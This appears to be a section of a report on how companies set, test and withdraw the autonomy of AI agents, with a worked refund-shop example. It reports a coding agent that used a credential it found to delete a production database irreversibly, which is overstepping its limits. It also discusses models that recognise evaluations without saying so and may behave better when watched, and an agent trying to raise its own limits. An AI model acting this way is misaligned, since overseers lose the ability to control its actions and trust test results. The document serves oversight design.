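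According to Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found a credential on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the Railway account. A person who deleted the database from Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent instead sent one request through Railway's programming interface, which deleted the database immediately and, apparently, irreversibly.

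Crane said the backups were gone, while Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable. Railway eventually recovered all the data, perhaps from the off-site backups it keeps for disasters. The OECD's early summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), mentions significant data loss but not the recovery.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026), and Abdelwahab adds that the company now delays deleting backups too. This would have protected PocketOS, because Crane noticed the loss quickly. But if a company closes for the weekend and an agent deletes its database at six on Friday evening, the 48 hours run out before anyone returns on Monday. Backups in a separate account would survive, provided the agent can't find a credential for that account as well.

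## Setting, testing and changing an agent's autonomy

A company that can stop its agent and undo most of its mistakes still has to decide which actions the agent may take alone. It also has to find out how well people and software check the other actions. Laws and official guidance set some minimum requirements but leave most of the decision to the company.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

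- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 14 requires these abilities but sets no minimum rate for catching problems and no maximum time for stopping a system. It also requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

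These requirements don't apply yet. Under a 2026 amendment to the Act, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of what they are used for, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An online shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't cover it.

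Singapore's guidance is more specific about agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, any other actions the user chooses, and unusual behaviour, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. The system should refuse an action if the supervisors are unreachable or if the action is of a new kind that no approval policy covers.

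IMDA also advises companies to audit their reviewers by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate, like the 3% among Claude Code users, may be a sign that reviewers approve actions without checking them, but it is also compatible with careful review.

In their companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that people can't approve every action in a long chain, so they recommend human decisions at points chosen for their risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also recommend that developers relax approval requirements when performance data shows that an agent is reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The principle doesn't specify how much data is enough.

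### Rules that legitimise weak oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and found that they assumed, without testing, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argued that the evidence suggests people can't, and that the policies therefore do harm by giving governments a false sense of security about adopting faulty algorithms and letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the results. Similarly, a company could satisfy a rule that requires a person to review every command an agent issues, even if the reviewer approves most of the dangerous ones.

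Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" and names automation bias, so a reviewer who approves everything might not satisfy it. However, *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that a duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness also may not be enough, since teaching Skitka's students about the bias prevented only some of their errors.

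Another reply is that weak oversight should be improved, not abandoned. Green partly agrees, and proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise argue that agents need more than a human in the loop. They discuss auditing finished work, monitoring the agent in real time and steering it.

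Green's criticism is strong against rules that only require a reviewer to be present, but much weaker against rules that require the company to measure what the reviewer catches. Neither Article 14 nor the Singapore documents clearly require such measurement.

### The dispute over full autonomy

Some researchers would rule out the most autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people grow as they hand over more control to agents. The most autonomous agents on their scale write and run new code. As one example of the value of human control, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

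Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* calls balancing autonomy and oversight a central tension in designing agents. In its later study of how people use agents, Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules to prescribe how people should supervise agents. Requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", so the test should be whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

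Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules. It also acknowledges that its evidence comes mostly from software engineering. If checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, as it may in law or medicine, people may be slower to move from approving actions to monitoring them.

A company could accept both positions, because one opposes removing human control and the other opposes requiring approval for every action. They do conflict over agents that a person could stop in principle but not in time. When an agent can delete a database in nine seconds, the ability to intervene is of very little use, but it becomes much more useful if the database's owner has a week to reverse the deletion.

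The argument against full autonomy is also incomplete. Even if risk always rises with autonomy, the benefits may rise too, and the alternative may be a tired person who makes more mistakes than the agent. This objection is persuasive for small refunds, where the shop can count the mistakes and afford them, but much less so for missile warnings. A company therefore can't sensibly choose one level of autonomy for everything an agent does and has to set it for each action.

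### Sorting a refund agent's actions

An online shop might receive 500 refund requests a day and want an agent to handle them. The agent reads the order, the delivery record and the customer's message, then pays, refuses or asks for more information. The shop sorts these actions by how much a mistake could cost and whether the shop could undo it.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Treatment |
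|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Almost none | Nothing to undo | Automatic |
| Issue a small store credit | Value of the credit | Until the customer spends it | Automatic |
| Refund up to \$10 | Up to \$10 | Rarely | Automatic, within a daily total |
| Refund \$10 to \$1,500 | Up to \$1,500 | Rarely | Automated review |
| Refund more than \$1,500 | The whole amount | Rarely | Automated review, then human approval |
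| Refuse a refund | A wronged customer | If the customer complains | Automated review, with a right to appeal to a person |
| Close an account for suspected fraud | A lost customer | Partly | Human approval |
| Send a refund to a different account | The whole amount | Rarely | Prohibited |
| Raise its own limits | Hard to bound | Not reliably | Prohibited |

The dollar limits come from the rule for when to ask, which compares the harm a review prevents with what the review costs. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong and the shop loses the full amount of each one. An automated reviewer costs 5 cents per refund and stops 80% of the wrong refunds and 1% of the good ones. A person then decides each stopped refund correctly for \$2. Together, the two steps cost about 9 cents per refund on average and save 0.8% of the refund's value, so they are worthwhile for refunds above about \$11.

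Human approval is worthwhile only if it catches enough of the errors that the automated reviewer misses. Only about 0.2% of the refunds that pass the automated reviewer are wrong. If staff catch 75% of those, spend \$2 of time on each review, and wrongly refuse 3% of good refunds at a cost of \$10 each in lost goodwill, their approval is worthwhile for refunds above about \$1,500. Without the automated reviewer, the threshold would be about \$300.

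If staff catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold rises to about \$8,300. So a shop that hasn't measured its staff's catch rate could be paying for many approvals that cost more than they save. Large refunds probably attract more fraud, which would lower the threshold. Holding refunds for an hour before paying them would raise the threshold, because staff could cancel some of the mistakes.

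Wrong refusals are easy to overlook because the shop loses no money at first, and a reviewer who sees only payments never sees them. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that people affected by an agent may never have delegated anything to it, and need their own ways to learn of a decision, contest it and get a remedy. Letting customers appeal to a person gives them these, and the shop also learns about mistakes its reviewers can't see.

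OpenAI used a similar division for Operator, its web-browsing agent, according to Bengio and colleagues. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences and required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. It declined some high-risk tasks.

The harness should enforce the table with its own checks, because the model might misread or forget the table. Besanson proposes a way to turn legal and company rules into such checks. Hard limits block an action before or while it runs, softer limits can trigger a response afterwards, and a third group of rules sends the decision to a person. In a simulated purchasing task, this design allowed no violations of hard limits as long as the checks were exact. When Besanson added errors to the checks, violations returned roughly in proportion to the errors. The shop can check exactly whether a refund is going back to the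 original card, but it has no exact test for suspected fraud.

IMDA describes a stricter version of the daily total, used by Terminal 3, a data privacy company with a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay in total. Special hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

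### Testing the oversight

The shop assumed that its staff catch 75% of the wrong refunds that reach them. To measure the real rate, it can create refund requests with known faults, such as a parcel the customer never sent back or a second claim for the same order, and mix them with the day's work, with the harness set to block payment on them. The shop should also include difficult but valid requests, or it won't learn the false alarm rate.

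Suppose staff catch 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 84%. If those 45 were 40 of the 50 errors worth \$20 each and 5 of the 10 worth \$2,000 each, staff prevented only 51% of the potential losses. The shop should report both percentages and test the automated reviewer separately to find out what each check adds.

A timed stop drill measures how long people take to stop a faulty agent. Someone starts a harmless fault in a copy of the system, such as a stream of duplicate refunds to dummy accounts, without warning the staff on duty. The clock starts at the first wrong refund and stops when the last one finishes, which may be some time after a person presses the stop button. If the real agent can pay 20 refunds a minute, averaging \$30 each, a delay of six minutes could cost the shop \$3,600.

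Some drills should take place at night and at weekends, when fewer people are available. The slowest result is more useful than the average, but it may still be too optimistic. If conditions stay the same, an eleventh drill has a 1 in 11 chance of taking longer than all of the first ten. After each drill, staff should look for refunds that the agent paid but didn't record, because a restarted agent might pay them again.

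Staff test recovery with a trial restore, in which they rebuild yesterday's orders and customer records from a backup on a separate system and compare them with a copy they know to be correct. They record how much they recovered, how long it took and how much recent work is missing. Recovery time matters even when no data is lost. PocketOS eventually got all its data back, but its outage lasted 30 hours. The shop should also practise cancelling a batch of store credits, because its decision to issue them automatically depends on being able to cancel them.

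### Agents that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Testing may also be unreliable, because an agent might behave better if it realises it is being tested.

Models don't always reveal that they have recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, cites earlier tests by the same government body in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%.

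A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. If it suspected a test in 80% of tests and 79% of real jobs, its suspicion would hardly help it tell them apart, and its test results might be a fair guide to its work. Test results are most likely to mislead if the model can distinguish tests from real jobs and has a reason to act differently.

This affects some of the shop's tests more than others. Planted errors test the reviewers, so the agent's suspicions make little difference. A stop drill is also fairly reliable if the harness can end the run without the agent's cooperation. A drill that relies on the agent to finish neatly is less informative, because the agent might cooperate only in drills. The results of the agent's own trial runs before release are most at risk.

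Real refunds are better evidence, but an agent may also behave differently once it learns that nobody is reviewing its work. The shop can reduce this problem by reviewing a random sample of refunds, without telling the agent which ones, and continuing after the shop relaxes its approval requirements.

### How much clean work is enough

Before relaxing approval for a class of refunds, the shop needs to know how often the agent gets them wrong. Suppose each refund fails independently with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ refunds is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

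$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the shop will tolerate one failure in 1,000 refunds, it needs about 3,000 refunds with no failures.

That calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. If reviewers catch only a share $d$ of failures, the shop needs

$$n \approx \frac{3}{d\,p}.$$

It needs 4,000 clean refunds if the catch rate is 75%, and about 22,000 if the rate is 13.6%. The measured catch rate is uncertain, so a careful shop would use the lower end of its confidence interval, 63%, which raises the requirement from 4,000 to about 4,800.

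A record with one failure is still useful. The upper bound becomes about $4.7/n$, so a shop with perfect reviewers needs about 4,700 refunds instead of 3,000. But the shop should find out what went wrong before it counts any further. The formula treats all failures alike, so it understates the importance of one that could have cost \$50,000.

Refunds often aren't independent either. A faulty batch of kettles may produce dozens of nearly identical requests, and an agent that handles one correctly will probably do the same with the rest. If refunds come in groups of 30 and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 3,000 refunds provide about as much evidence as 770 independent ones. The upper bound is then about 1 in 260.

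The same arithmetic applies to restores. After 20 successful trial restores in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. To show with 95% confidence that restores work at least 95% of the time, the shop would need 59 successes without a failure.

Records of this kind are useful for common actions with small losses but almost useless for rare disasters. If a mistake costs \$1 million and a perfect review costs \$2, the agent should act alone only if its failure rate is below 1 in 500,000. Showing that would take 1.5 million actions without a failure, or more than eight years of the shop's refunds. For such actions, the company should keep human approval, prohibit the action or find a way to limit the loss.

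A clean record also doesn't show what would happen after a failure. Zhu and Cai propose "justified delegation". Under this standard, an agent gets a wider range of actions only where evidence supports its limits, failure detection, safe recovery, human control and the record of where information and actions came from. By that standard, the shop shouldn't raise the agent's limits after 4,000 clean refunds if the last stop drill failed.

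The shop can then widen the agent's autonomy in steps. It might raise the limit for human approval from \$1,500 to \$2,000 and keep reviewing a random tenth of refunds between those amounts. IMDA also recommends a gradual rollout with continued monitoring, because nobody can test every situation before release.

### When the record stops counting

The 4,000 clean refunds are evidence about a particular arrangement, which Zhu and Cai describe as a combination of the model, the harness, the environment and the person or institution that delegates the work. Changing any of these can change the results. Zhu and Cai cite SWE-agent, a coding agent whose developers found that the design of its commands and feedback strongly affected its performance.

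A new model is the clearest reason to start again, because even a better model may fail in different places. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested differed widely in how readily they asked for help. A new tool also makes new mistakes possible. An agent given access to customers' addresses for the first time could send a parcel to the wrong one, and its old record contains no evidence of how often it would. The old record is also less useful for new tasks. If the shop starts selling furniture, the agent's record with kettles is little evidence of how it will handle damaged sofas that nobody can post back.

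The shop does not choose every change. A supplier may update the model, or fraudsters may learn which stories the agent accepts. The shop should therefore keep using the same version of the model where it can, and compare recent requests with those in the record.

Restarting from zero after every small change would be excessive. IMDA recommends that companies define in advance which changes trigger a review and sort them by how much scrutiny they need. Correcting a spelling mistake in an email template might need none. For a new model, the shop could replay old requests without paying any refunds and have staff examine every decision that differs from the original. That would find many problems, but a replay can't show how customers would respond to the new model's questions, and the model may detect that it is being tested. The shop should therefore require approval for live refunds again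 for a period after the replay.

### Taking autonomy back

The shop should decide what will withdraw autonomy before it grants any, since managers who have come to rely on the agent will be tempted to explain away a bad week. Some events justify an immediate return to human approval:

- an attempt to pay a different account or change the agent's own limits
- a single loss above an agreed amount
- a failed stop drill or trial restore
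- a fall in the reviewers' catch rate below the figure used to set the limits
- an unexplained change in the kinds of refund the agent pays.

Ordinary failures need a threshold for withdrawing autonomy, because a few will happen even if the agent is as reliable as the shop requires. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and staff find every failure, four or more failures in 1,000 refunds will occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so four is a reasonable threshold. With a threshold of one, the shop would withdraw autonomy in 63% of 1,000-refund periods.

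The share of refunds that staff continue to review affects how quickly the shop notices a decline. Suppose the failure rate jumps to 1%, or five bad refunds a day, while staff review a random tenth of refunds and catch 75% of the failures they see. They will take almost three days on average to find the first one, and the agent will have made about 13 bad refunds by then. Reviewing a fifth of the refunds would halve the delay. A three-day delay may be acceptable for \$30 refunds but probably isn't for \$1,500 ones.

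The harness can withdraw autonomy automatically, but a person should decide when to restore it. The withdrawal can also be limited to certain tasks. If the agent starts to misjudge damaged furniture, the shop can require approval only for furniture refunds. If the agent tries to change its own limits, the shop should pause all the agent's work until someone understands why.

Withdrawing an agent's autonomy works only if people are available to take over. Reviewing 500 refunds a day at two minutes each takes almost 17 hours, which is more than two full-time employees' work. A shop that dismissed its refund staff after a good year can't immediately go back to having people approve every refund. IMDA warns that losing employees' skills can threaten business continuity, and advises companies to maintain those skills. The shop's first estimate of the agent's savings should include the cost of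 keeping a few trained employees in practice.
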